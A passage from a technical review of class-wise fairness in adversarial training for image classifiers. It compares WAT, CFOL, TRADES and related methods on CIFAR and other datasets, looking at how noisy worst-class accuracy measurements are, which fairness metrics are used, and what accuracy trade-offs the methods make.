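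The rest of the linear bound is also weak for images. One term grows with $K^2$ and, when the weights have Euclidean length at most $W$, with the square root of the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10 that term alone is about $1.6\,W/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ now stands for the margin, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the margin is considerably larger than $W$.

### Loss and accuracy

Even a perfect guarantee about the largest class loss would not quite be a guarantee about worst-class robust accuracy. Cross-entropy depends on how confident the network is, so the class with the highest loss need not be the one with the most errors. Here is an example with made-up numbers for attacked images:

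| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images misclassified | 60% | 30% |
| Probability of the correct class on those images | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the correct class on the other images | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.87 | 1.46 |

The network classifies class B correctly far more often than class A, but its few mistakes on B are very confident. A class adversary that uses cross-entropy would therefore move weight from A to B. WAT has this weakness because it sets its class weights using the TRADES loss, which includes cross-entropy on clean images. CFOL's class adversary counts errors instead, so it would choose A.

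A class's loss still limits its error rate. When the network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. The error rate of a class is therefore at most its average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. Making the largest class loss small enough would guarantee a low error rate for every class, but for both classes in the table the bound is at least 100% and so guarantees nothing.

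Using cross-entropy in place of classification error is harder to justify for the attacker who perturbs the images. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy is an upper bound on classification error. Minimising an upper bound makes sense for the learner, but an attacker who maximises one may not cause any errors.

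In their example, restated for ten classes, the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first makes the network assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes, with 0.11 for the correct class and no more than 0.10 for any other. The second makes it assign 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a wrong one. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first because its loss is 2.2, compared with 0.71 for the second. The attack then fails because the image is still correctly classified, whereas the second perturbation would have produced an adversarial example.

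They propose giving the attacker and the learner different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises the margin by which that class's score exceeds the correct one's, then uses the perturbation with the largest margin overall. If any adversarial example exists within the perturbation radius, exact maximisation finds one. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images. This requires nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and would require 99 on CIFAR-100.

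The practical gain seems moderate. On nine of the strongest published CIFAR-10 networks, the new attack gave average robust accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's. For a ResNet-18 trained against 10-step PGD, measured robust accuracy was 43.6% under the new attack and 45.9% under 40-step PGD. Training against the new attack gave about the same best result as training against PGD, but it nearly removed the late decline from robust overfitting. Accuracy under 10-step PGD ended at 45.4% instead of 39.9%. Less overfitting could help CFOL in particular, since its class adversary relies on errors on training images, though Robey and colleagues did not test class weighting.

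The regret bounds for Hedge and Exp3 still hold when the attack is weak, but they apply only to the errors that attack finds. In actual training, CFOL's theorem therefore bounds errors under 7-step PGD. Stronger attacks lower accuracy most in the weak classes, so a class adversary that relies on PGD probably underestimates the errors of those classes most.

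## How precisely can the accuracy of the weakest class be measured?

On CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy is measured on 10,000 test images, but the accuracy of each class is measured on only 1,000. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 100. Worst-class robust accuracy is therefore noisier than the average. It also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates, and it can change by several points between repeats of the same training run.

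### Sampling error

If a network would correctly classify a share $a$ of all attacked images from a class, its measured accuracy on $n$ test images from that class has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$.

| Measurement | Images | Accuracy | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 average | 10,000 | 50% | 0.50 |
| One CIFAR-10 class, test set | 1,000 | 30% | 1.45 |
| One CIFAR-10 class, WAT's validation set | 300 | 30% | 2.65 |
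| One CIFAR-100 class, test set | 100 | 3% | 1.71 |

A 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either side. WAT's worst-class accuracy of 30.1% under AutoAttack could therefore reflect a true value anywhere from 27% to 33%, and its lead of 0.9 points over the next best method in that experiment is nine test images. (Comparisons between methods are probably a bit more precise than this, because the methods share test images and tend to fail on the same ones.)

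On CIFAR-100, the standard error of the weakest class's accuracy is more than half of the accuracy itself. Each image accounts for one percentage point, so the 4% that Pethick and colleagues report for CFOL's weakest class, against 0% for ordinary adversarial training, is a difference of four images. The network may still have some robustness on a class measured at 0%, since a class with a true robust accuracy of 3% would score zero about one time in twenty.

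### Why the minimum comes out too low

Suppose two CIFAR-10 classes both have a true robust accuracy of 30%. On a particular test set, one might score 31% and the other 29%, so the published worst-class accuracy would be 29%. The published figure can exceed 30% only if both classes score above 30%. On average, the lower of the two scores is 0.8 points below the true value. With four tied classes, the lowest score is 1.5 points below it on average.

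The bias is worse on CIFAR-100. If ten classes all had a true accuracy of 5%, the lowest measured accuracy among them would average 2%.

The size of the bias depends on how many classes have close to the lowest accuracy. After ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the cat class is usually well below the others, so there is hardly any bias. WAT and CFOL raise the accuracy of the weakest classes, which leaves more classes nearly tied for lowest. The bias therefore probably makes worst-class training look slightly worse than it is, though on CIFAR-10 by only about a percentage point.

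One could find the weakest class on one set of images and measure its accuracy on another. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen class, but that class may not be the true weakest, so the estimate tends to be higher than the true minimum. Reporting it alongside the lowest class accuracy measured on a single set would bracket the true minimum, at least on average.

### Differences between training runs

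Sampling error concerns one fixed network. Training a second network with a different random seed, which changes the starting parameters and the order of the images, adds another source of variation. Pethick and colleagues trained three networks with each method on CIFAR-10 and give the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy under PGD-20:

| | Ordinary AT | CFOL |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all classes | 51.6% ± 0.3 | 50.1% ± 0.1 |
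| Two weakest classes | 25.4% ± 4.3 | 33.9% ± 4.0 |
| Weakest class | 20.7% ± 2.5 | 30.8% ± 5.2 |

The accuracy of the weakest class varies a lot between runs, while the average accuracy barely changes. All the runs use the same test images, so most of this variation must come from training. Plausibly, the boundary between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, can settle in different places in different runs. Moving it raises the accuracy of one class and lowers that of the other, which hardly affects the average.

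CFOL's mean is 10.2 points higher than that of ordinary training. With three runs of each method and standard deviations this large, a 95% confidence interval for the difference goes from about −1 to 21 points. The gain is very likely real, since Pethick and colleagues also find gains on other datasets, but its size is quite uncertain. In their main table, which shows one run of each method, ordinary training reaches 23.5% and CFOL reaches 32.0%, both above the three-run means.

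The weakest class can also change from run to run. If cats score 30% and deer 36% in one run, and the reverse in the next, each class averages 33%, but both networks have a worst-class accuracy of 30%. Someone deploying a single network should care about the 30%, so the "weakest class" row rightly takes the minimum within each run before averaging across runs.

Worst-class accuracy is unstable even within a single run. Following earlier work, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* that it fluctuates significantly while average robust accuracy is converging. For every method they compare, they therefore keep the checkpoint with the highest mean of the two accuracies. This seems sensible, but it doesn't replace repeated runs. Li and Liu give one figure per method with no spread between seeds, so it is hard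 to know how much of any small difference in their tables would remain in a second run.

### Averaging over several weak classes

Averaging over more than one weak class reduces the noise. Pethick and colleagues report the average accuracy of the weakest 20% of classes, which means two classes on CIFAR-10 and twenty on CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues use the weakest 10% on CIFAR-100, partly because each class has few test images. Ten classes have 1,000 test images between them, so at an accuracy of 5% the standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points for one class to 0.7 for ten.

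Averaging the accuracy of the ten weakest classes greatly reduces sampling error on CIFAR-100, although the ten lowest scores out of a hundred are still low partly by chance. Averaging reduces the variation between runs less. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the average accuracy of the two weakest classes varies about as much as the accuracy of the weakest one. The average also doesn't measure accuracy against an attacker who can choose the class, since that attacker will pick the weakest one.

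### Variance and normalised standard deviation

Several papers instead summarise the disparity by the variance of the class accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_K$ around their mean $\bar a$,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2.$$

The variance in accuracy between classes uses every class, so sampling error affects it much less than the lowest class accuracy. For a TRADES network on CIFAR-100, figures from Zhao and colleagues imply a standard deviation between classes of 17.8 percentage points under AutoAttack. Removing the part due to sampling error would lower it only to about 17.4.

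The variance of accuracy across classes does not reflect how high the accuracy is. A network with 60% robust accuracy on nine classes and 50% on the tenth has a higher variance than one with 40% on every class, although it is more accurate on all ten. Halving every class's accuracy would cut the variance by three quarters.

Zhao and colleagues use the normalised standard deviation, which divides the standard deviation by the average accuracy. Halving every accuracy leaves this measure unchanged, which is an improvement on the plain standard deviation, but a measure of robustness should get worse. A network with 40% accuracy on every class still gets a perfect score.

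This matters for real comparisons. Li and Liu tested several methods with the CW attack, which targets the margin between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score. One was cost-sensitive learning, an older technique for imbalanced data that Benz and colleagues had applied to this problem. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Method | Average | Weakest class | Variance | Normalised standard deviation |
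|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.4% | 24.1% | 0.0269 | 0.33 |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 41.6% | 31.3% | 0.0027 | 0.12 |
| WAT | 47.6% | 33.3% | 0.0147 | 0.25 |

WAT is more accurate than cost-sensitive learning both on average and on the weakest class, but its accuracy varies much more across classes by either measure of spread. Cost-sensitive learning has more even accuracy largely because it does worse on the strong classes.

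### WAT's ρ and the fairness elasticity coefficient

Li and Liu propose a measure that combines the two accuracies. Let $A_{\text{wc}}$ and $\bar A$ be the worst-class and average robust accuracy of the new method, and let $A^0_{\text{wc}}$ and $\bar A^0$ be those of a baseline. Then

$$\rho=\frac{A_{\text{wc}}-A^0_{\text{wc}}}{A^0_{\text{wc}}}-\frac{\bar A^0-\bar A}{\bar A^0}.$$

This is the relative gain on the weakest class minus the relative loss on average. With TRADES as the baseline, WAT raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 21.7% to 30.1% and lowered the average from 48.64% to 46.04%, so

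$$\rho=\frac{8.4}{21.7}-\frac{2.60}{48.64}=0.387-0.053=0.334.$$

Dividing by the baseline determines how much the weakest class's accuracy counts relative to the average. Here a point on the weakest class counts as much as 2.2 points on the average. One could defend that ratio, but nobody chose it, and it changes with the baseline. On CIFAR-100, the TRADES baseline has 1% accuracy on its weakest class and 23.57% on average, so the ratio rises to 23.6. A nearly useless network with 2% robust accuracy on every class would count as an improvement on TRADES, with a ρ of +0.085.

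On CIFAR-100, a single test image can decide the result. When Li and Liu applied a reweighting method from Xu and colleagues to this dataset, worst-class accuracy under the CW attack rose from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image. That image added 1.0 to ρ, which came to 0.900 after subtracting the loss in average accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the weakest class stayed at 1% and the same method's ρ was −0.105. If the baseline's accuracy on its weakest class is zero, as it can be with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-100, ρ is undefined.

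Even on CIFAR-10, ρ depends heavily on how well the baseline happened to turn out. Three groups have trained both TRADES and WAT with a ResNet-18 and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Experiment | TRADES, average / weakest | WAT, average / weakest | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | 48.6% / 21.7% | 46.0% / 30.1% | 0.33 |
| Zhi and colleagues | 49.5% / 24.5% | 46.8% / 30.9% | 0.21 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 48.2% / 25.9% | 46.0% / 29.5% | 0.09 |

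WAT's accuracies are very similar across the three experiments, but ρ varies by more than a factor of three, mostly because the TRADES network's accuracy on its weakest class ranges from 21.7% to 25.9%.

The fairness elasticity coefficient of Zhi and colleagues is ρ on another scale. They define it as the exponential of the relative gain on the weakest class divided by the exponential of the relative loss on average, which equals $e^{\rho}$. The two measures therefore rank methods in the same order when they use the same baseline. (The name is slightly misleading, because an elasticity in economics is the ratio of two relative changes and this coefficient depends on their difference.) A coefficient above 1 corresponds to a positive ρ, and raising accuracy on the weakest class from 1% to 2% multiplies the coefficient by 2.7.

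Values from different papers are comparable only if their baselines match. Zhi and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.89 for WAT on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while Li and Liu's 0.334 corresponds to 1.40. Zhi and colleagues' value is higher because their baseline is ordinary adversarial training, which reaches only 18.8% on its weakest class. Against their own TRADES network, the coefficient would be 1.23. The two accuracies, with their spread over several runs, are more informative than any of these combinations.

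### An audit without attacks

All of these measures start from accuracy under an attack, which may miss adversarial examples. *GF-Score*, published in April 2026, avoids attacks altogether. It builds on an existing measure called the GREAT Score, which gives each image $x$ with correct class $y$ the value

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{\sigma_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}\sigma_j(x),\,0\Big\}.$$

Here $\sigma_j(x)$ is the network's output for class $j$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A misclassified image scores zero, and a confident correct answer scores up to 1.25. In the theory behind the score, $g(x)$ is a certified lower bound on the Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to change the prediction. The GREAT Score is the average of $g$ over all images. The audit averages $g$ over each class separately, so the class scores average exactly to the overall score.

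The audit covers 22 publicly available robust networks, 17 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. Cat has the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dog in the other four. With 1,000 images per class, the paper's error bound of ±0.069 holds for all class scores simultaneously. In the four networks where dog scores lowest, cat is second lowest and within 0.015 of dog, so it is uncertain which of the two is weaker. Cat is among the two weakest classes in all 17 networks, which agrees with the attack-based results of Tian and colleagues.

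The paper also finds that networks with higher overall scores have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes, and suggests that improving overall robustness may make fairness worse. The rank correlation between overall score and gap, calculated from the published CIFAR-10 figures, is 0.90. But the correlation between overall score and the weakest class's score is higher, at 0.93, and relative inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, tends to fall as the overall score rises, with a correlation of −0.81. In the network with the highest overall score, the class scores range from 0.335 to 0.654, a factor of two. In one of the lower-scoring networks they range from 0.024 to 0.258, a factor of eleven, so it would be odd to call that network fairer because its gap is smaller.

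The scores also depend on how confident a network is. Two CIFAR-10 networks with similar accuracy under AutoAttack, 74.5% and 72.9%, have overall scores of 0.111 and 0.488. Replacing the overall score with AutoAttack accuracy lowers the correlation with the gap from 0.90 to 0.60.

The word "certified" needs caution for the same reason. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant doesn't change its predictions or its adversarial examples, but it pushes $g$ towards 1.25 for every correctly classified image. Read literally, the bound would then certify a large radius even for an undefended network. It is safer to treat the score as an average margin of confidence. This differs from accuracy because a class in which half the images have a large margin and half have none can outscore a class in which every image has a moderate one.

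On ImageNet, the weakest class has an accuracy between 0.000 and 0.009 in all five networks. With 50 test images per class and 1,000 classes, the same error bound is about ±0.41. The lowest of 1,000 noisy scores would be close to zero even if every class's true accuracy were somewhat higher.

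## What is gained for the weakest class, and at what cost?

In their original papers, WAT and CFOL each raised the robust accuracy of the weakest CIFAR-10 class by about 8 points under AutoAttack and lowered the average by 2 to 3 points. Most later experiments by other groups show smaller gains, mainly because the weakest class was already more robust in their baselines. On datasets with a hundred or more classes, the gain for the weakest class is only a few more test images classified correctly under attack.

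### WAT against TRADES

Li and Liu trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many parameters, with TRADES and with WAT. All training ran for 100 epochs under the same settings, using a 10-step attack and a perturbation radius of 8/255. The table gives average and weakest-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack, the CW attack and AutoAttack.

| Network and attack | TRADES, average / weakest | WAT, average / weakest |
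|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-100 | 51.7% / 25.2% | 49.1% / 36.6% |
| ResNet-18, CW | 50.4% / 24.1% | 47.6% / 33.3% |
| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.6% / 21.7% | 46.0% / 30.1% |
| WideResNet, PGD-100 | 53.7% / 23.3% | 51.5% / 34.9% |
| WideResNet, CW | 53.2% / 22.8% | 50.9% / 33.4% |
| WideResNet, AutoAttack | 51.2% / 20.9% | 49.1% / 30.7% |

WAT raises accuracy on the weakest class by 8.4 to 11.6 points and lowers average accuracy by 2.1 to 2.8 points. For both networks, the gain is smallest under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would somewhat overstate it.

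The fall in the average understates what the stronger classes lose. With the ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, the average drops by 2.6 points even though the weakest class, a tenth of the test set, gains at least 8.4, so the other nine classes must lose at least 3.8 points on average. Both cats and deer gained, so the average loss for the remaining eight is larger.

On CIFAR-100, Li and Liu report that WAT's weakest-class accuracy was at least one point, or one test image, higher than that of every other method they compared, under each of the three attacks. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports 22.9% average accuracy and 3% weakest-class accuracy for WAT under AutoAttack, against 23.6% and 1% for TRADES. Its TRADES figures match Li and Liu's to the second decimal, so it probably quotes their results. By these figures, WAT classifies two more images correctly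 in its weakest class than TRADES does in its own, but WAT's average accuracy is 0.7 points lower.

### CFOL on six tests

Pethick and colleagues compared CFOL with ordinary adversarial training rather than with TRADES. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and kept the epoch with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images. They tuned CFOL's settings for the weakest class on CIFAR-10 and mostly reused them on the other datasets, so those datasets are a cleaner test. The attack is PGD-20 in every row except the second. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

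| Test | AT, average / weakest | CFOL, average / weakest |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4% / 23.5% | 50.1% / 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 46.4% / 12.6% | 44.4% / 20.7% |
| Imagenette | 62.9% / 28.5% | 61.8% / 39.1% |
| STL-10 | 36.9% / 5.9% | 37.6% / 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.2% / 0% | 25.2% / 4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 23.5% / 0% | 20.2% / 2% |

The 32.0% on CIFAR-10 came from the best of four step sizes, and the mean over all four is 29.4%. CFOL raised accuracy on cats and deer to about the level of birds and dogs. With VGG-16, an older architecture, accuracy on the weakest class also rose, from 19.4% to 30.7%, while average accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

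The AutoAttack row probably describes a different CFOL network from the first row, since its clean accuracies match those of the network with step size $5\times10^{-6}$. That network scored 49.6% on average and 30.0% on its weakest class under PGD-20. AutoAttack, the stronger attack, therefore lowered weakest-class accuracy by about 9 points for CFOL and about 11 for ordinary training, and most of the gap between the methods remained.

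STL-10 is the only dataset in the table where the average also rose. The rise is 0.7 points on 8,000 test images, a little over one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The gain for the weakest class is much larger than sampling error, but it comes from a single pair of runs. That class's accuracy doubled, which is surprising for such a mild intervention. STL-10 has only 5,000 training images, so with the usual step size and 200 epochs, a class whose error rate stayed 0.3 above the others would end up with about 13% of the samples instead of 10%.

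The trade-off looks much worse with many classes. On CIFAR-100, mean robust accuracy rose by 1.3 points for the weakest twenty classes, from 6.5% to 7.7%, but fell by 4.0 points for the other eighty. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose by 2.9 points for the weakest forty classes and fell by 4.8 for the other 160. The weakest class's clean accuracy improved far more, from 6% to 25% on CIFAR-100 and from 2% to 16% on Tiny ImageNet.

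### The price of each extra point

Both methods have a setting that trades average accuracy for worst-class accuracy. Li and Liu varied WAT's step size on CIFAR-10 with these results under AutoAttack:

| Step size | Average | Weakest class | Average points lost per point gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (no class weights) | 48.6% | 21.7% | |
| 0.01 | 47.7% | 22.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 47.1% | 28.1% | 0.1 |
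| 0.1 | 46.0% | 30.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 31.1% | 2.1 |

The ratio for the smallest step size means little, because the gain there is only nine test images. The loss in average accuracy then grows quickly with step size. A step size of 0.05 gives three quarters of the gain that Li and Liu get at 0.1, with about 60% of the loss in average accuracy. Raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.5 adds one more point for the weakest class under AutoAttack but lowers average accuracy by two points, and under the CW attack the weakest class gets slightly worse.

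CFOL shows a similar pattern when Pethick and colleagues change its uniform share $\gamma$, the fraction of sampling that doesn't depend on the class adversary. Compared with the three-run means for ordinary training, $\gamma=0.9$ raised weakest-class accuracy by 6.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.5. The gain and loss were 9.0 and 0.7 points at $\gamma=0.7$, and 10.2 and 1.5 points at $\gamma=0.5$. Weakest-class accuracy varies too much between runs to identify the best $\gamma$, but average accuracy is stable enough to show that more than half of the loss at $\gamma=0.5$ comes from lowering $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.5. A practitioner who cares about both accuracies should probably start at 0.7.

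### How much comes from choosing the checkpoint?

In the most important control in either paper, Pethick and colleagues also chose the checkpoint for both methods by worst-class accuracy on the held-out images, to see how much of CFOL's gain comes from keeping a better epoch.

| Checkpoint chosen by | AT, average / weakest | CFOL, average / weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy | 51.4% / 23.5% | 50.1% / 32.0% |
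| Worst-class robust accuracy | 49.1% / 28.6% | 49.4% / 32.6% |

Changing the rule improves ordinary training by 5.1 points on its weakest class, which is 60% of the 8.5-point gain in the first row. CFOL gains only 0.6 points from the same change. When both methods use the new rule, CFOL's lead shrinks to 4.0 points.

However, gaining those 5.1 points through checkpoint selection lowers the average robust accuracy of ordinary training by 2.3 points, more than CFOL loses in the first row. In the second row, CFOL is slightly ahead on the average and clearly ahead on the weakest class. Its weakest class is also 6.8 points better on clean images. Class weighting therefore seems to provide a gain that selection alone can't, but the size of that gain is uncertain because each cell is a single run.

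In a second control, Pethick and colleagues trained a network normally, used its class accuracies to set fixed sampling weights, and trained again. The weakest class's accuracy stayed at 22% to 23%. However, they set the weights by a softmax of the negative accuracies, which is nearly uniform because accuracies lie between 0 and 1. Even in the stronger of their two versions, the weakest class's share of the samples would have risen only from 10% to about 12%. Because the weights changed so little, this control provides little evidence about whether training needs weights that adapt.

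### A rerun in which CFOL falls below TRADES

Zhi and colleagues trained both methods and both baselines themselves, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Each cell gives average and weakest-class robust accuracy.

| Method | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 49.6% / 22.0% | 49.9% / 22.4% | 47.0% / 18.8% |
| TRADES | 52.6% / 28.5% | 50.9% / 25.9% | 49.5% / 24.5% |
| CFOL | 47.5% / 32.3% | 46.0% / 25.6% | 43.0% / 22.1% |
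| WAT | 49.7% / 36.3% | 48.3% / 33.1% | 46.8% / 30.9% |

Under AutoAttack, CFOL has lower weakest-class and average accuracy than plain TRADES, which is not designed to help any particular class. CFOL still beats ordinary adversarial training on the weakest class, but by 3.3 points instead of the 8.1 that Pethick and colleagues found, and it lowers average accuracy by 4.0 points instead of 2.0.

The original experiment and the rerun gave similar results for CFOL. Under AutoAttack, its weakest class scored 20.7% in the original and 22.1% in the rerun, with averages of 44.4% and 43.0%. With ordinary training, the weakest class scored 12.6% in the original and 18.8% in the rerun. CFOL's gain for the weakest class was therefore smaller in the rerun mostly because the baseline was stronger.

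The base loss probably explains most of CFOL's shortfall against TRADES. CFOL trains on cross-entropy, and replacing ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, without any class weights, added 5.7 points to the weakest class in this rerun. It added 7.8 in *Confusional Spectral Regularization* and 9.1 in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, and raised average robust accuracy in all three. These weakest-class gains are about as large as CFOL's over the same baseline, so someone who uses ordinary adversarial training should try TRADES before any class weighting. A fairer comparison of the two weighting algorithms would run CFOL's sampler on the TRADES loss.

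CFOL's lead also depends on the strength of the attack. Its weakest class is 3.8 points ahead of TRADES's under PGD-100, but the lead disappears under CW. From PGD-100 to AutoAttack, CFOL loses 10.2 points on its weakest class, compared with 4.0 for TRADES and 5.4 for WAT. CFOL trains on PGD attacks and uses only those attacks to set its class weights, and many of the images it protects seem to be safe only from similar PGD attacks. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the original experiment AutoAttack lowered accuracy on the weakest class at least as much for ordinary training as for CFOL.

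Zhi and colleagues also kept CFOL's step size but trained for half as many epochs, which gives the class weights less time to move. This could explain a smaller gain on the weakest class, but not the lower average, since weights that move less should reduce the average less.

CFOL did better with a WideResNet-34-10. Its accuracy on the weakest class under AutoAttack was 27.8%, compared with 22.3% for ordinary training and 27.7% for TRADES, and its average accuracy was slightly higher than ordinary training's. On SVHN, it was worse than ordinary training by 10.2 points in average accuracy and 4.4 points in weakest-class accuracy.

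On STL-10, CFOL's average accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.0%, compared with 33.9% for ordinary training, and its average clean accuracy was 12.7 points lower. Class weighting is unlikely to explain such large drops, because with 5,000 training images, 100 epochs and the stated step size, no class could have received more than about 17% of the samples. Some other difference between the training setups is a more likely cause.

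### Do other reruns of WAT agree?

WAT has held up better on CIFAR-10. The next table lists its gains and losses relative to TRADES under AutoAttack, with each baseline taken from the same source as the WAT result.

| Source and network | Weakest class | Average | Average points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu, WideResNet-34-10 | +9.8 | −2.1 | 0.21 |
| *Confusional Spectral Regularization*, PreAct-ResNet18 | +10.0 | −2.9 | 0.29 |
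| Li and Liu, ResNet-18 | +8.4 | −2.6 | 0.31 |
| Zhi and colleagues, ResNet-18 | +6.4 | −2.7 | 0.43 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | +3.6 | −2.2 | 0.61 |
| Zhao and colleagues, MobileNet-v2 | +5.2 | −3.5 | 0.68 |
| Zhi and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | +2.6 | −2.1 | 0.80 |

In all seven comparisons, the weakest class gains and there is an accompanying loss. The loss is fairly stable, between 2.1 and 3.5 points, but the gain varies by a factor of almost four, mostly because the TRADES baselines differ, as they did in the comparison of $\rho$.

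Among the ResNet-18 experiments, Zhao and colleagues report the TRADES baseline with the highest worst-class accuracy. Their rule for choosing a checkpoint gives worst-class accuracy as much weight as average accuracy. As expected from the checkpoint control for CFOL, a rule that gives some weight to the weakest class improves the baseline and leaves less for class weighting to add. The 3.6-point gain they report for WAT may be the best single estimate of its benefit over a well-chosen TRADES checkpoint, though it too comes without a spread over seeds.

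The evidence from other datasets is weaker. Zhi and colleagues found that WAT raised accuracy on the weakest class by 3.8 points on SVHN but lowered the average by 3.5. On STL-10, it raised the weakest class by 2.6 points and lowered the average by 5.0.

Reruns of WAT on CIFAR-100 contradict each other. Zhi and colleagues report that WAT has an average accuracy of 26.0% under AutoAttack, higher than TRADES, but no gain on the weakest class. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 17.5%, compared with 23.6% for TRADES. In their run, accuracy on the weakest tenth of the classes rose from 3.2% to 3.8%, while average clean accuracy fell from 55.3% to 46.0%. Zhang and colleagues followed WAT's training settings, and their own method only tied with WAT on the weakest class. Noise from WAT's small validation set may explain part of the disagreement.

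### Clean accuracy, larger radii and unequal classes

In the original experiments, the weakest class also improved on clean images, and average accuracy fell only slightly. With WAT on a ResNet-18, average clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 81.0%, and the weakest class rose from 64.6% to 69.5%. In three runs with CFOL, average clean accuracy hardly changed (83.2% to 83.1%), and the weakest class rose from 57.5% to 68.4%.

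The gain in clean accuracy has not replicated well. In the three other experiments with WAT on networks of this size, average clean accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 2.3 points, and the weakest class's clean accuracy changed by +1.8, −0.1 and −3.1 points. When Zhi and colleagues trained CFOL, average clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points and the weakest class's by 0.7. On CIFAR-10, it is safest to expect a small loss in average clean accuracy and no reliable change for the weakest class.

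At a larger perturbation radius, the robust gain is about the same size and the clean gain is bigger. Pethick and colleagues trained and tested at 12/255, where CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy from 9.3% to 17.0% and lowered the average from 40.5% to 38.7%. On clean images, accuracy on the weakest class rose from 38.5% to 57.3%.

They also tried an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 5,000 training images and the smallest had 500. Ordinary training reached 21.4% on its weakest class. Two versions of CFOL improved this by a point or less, which is within sampling error. The best version, which used the class frequencies both as its starting weights and in place of the uniform share, reached 25.9% and lost 0.7 points on average. All versions improved average clean accuracy, by 2.9 to 4.7 points. They used the test set to choose checkpoints in this experiment,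 so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

### When is the trade worth making?

Whether to give up 0.2 or 0.8 points of average accuracy for a point on the weakest class depends on how often attackers will choose that class. Suppose a share $q$ of attacks target the network's weakest class and the rest are spread evenly over all classes. The network then classifies a share $qA_{\text{wc}}+(1-q)\bar A$ of attacked images correctly, where $A_{\text{wc}}$ is its worst-class robust accuracy and $\bar A$ its average. If class weighting adds $G$ points to the weakest class and takes $L$ points from the average, it helps when

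$$q>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Based on the results above, this threshold is between 18% and 45% for WAT on CIFAR-10. For CFOL on a ResNet-18, it is 19% using Pethick and colleagues' AutoAttack figures and 55% using Zhi and colleagues'. An attacker who always picks the weakest class is far above all of these thresholds, and one who picks images at random is below them.

The threshold is much higher in the CIFAR-100 results of Zhao and colleagues. WAT lost 6.0 points on average and gained 0.6 on the weakest ten classes, so it would help overall only if more than 90% of attacks targeted those ten.

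## Do other rules for weighting the classes do better?

Before WAT and CFOL, researchers had tried two simpler ways of weighting the classes. Two later methods limit how far the weights can move from equal weighting. On CIFAR-10, these two do about as well as WAT or somewhat better, and one of them needs only two extra epochs of training. It is hard to tell how much the weighting rule contributes to these results, because the methods also differ in their base loss, tuning and other details.

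### Cost-sensitive weights

Cost-sensitive learning multiplies each class's loss by a weight. In the version Benz and colleagues tried, every weight starts at 1. After each epoch, a class's weight goes up by 0.05 if its accuracy is at or below the average, and down by 0.05 otherwise.

This rule ignores the size of the gap, so a class one point below the average gains as much weight as a class 30 points below. The weights can also diverge quickly. After 10 epochs, a class that was always below average has three times the weight of one that was always above, and after 19 epochs it has 39 times as much. At 20 epochs the strong class's weight reaches zero, and the printed rule has no floor to stop it going negative. In practice the strong class's accuracy would probably fall below average before then, and its weight would start to rise again. The weights keep rising and falling until training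 ends.

With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, this raised the weakest class's robust accuracy by about 7 points but lowered the average from 48.8% to 40.2%, a loss of 1.2 points of average accuracy for each point the weakest class gained. In Li and Liu's comparison under the CW attack, the ratio was also 1.2 for cost-sensitive learning, but only 0.3 for WAT.

Fixed weights can sharply lower average accuracy too. In ordinary training, Benz and colleagues multiplied the loss on cats by 10, which raised clean accuracy on cats by 0.4 points and lowered the average by 2.1. Multiplying it by 100 raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 97.0%, but lowered the average from 92.9% to 60.9%.

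### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which splits robust error into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly only when they aren't attacked. In each class, neither error should exceed its average over all classes by more than a tolerance $\tau$ of 5 or 7 points.

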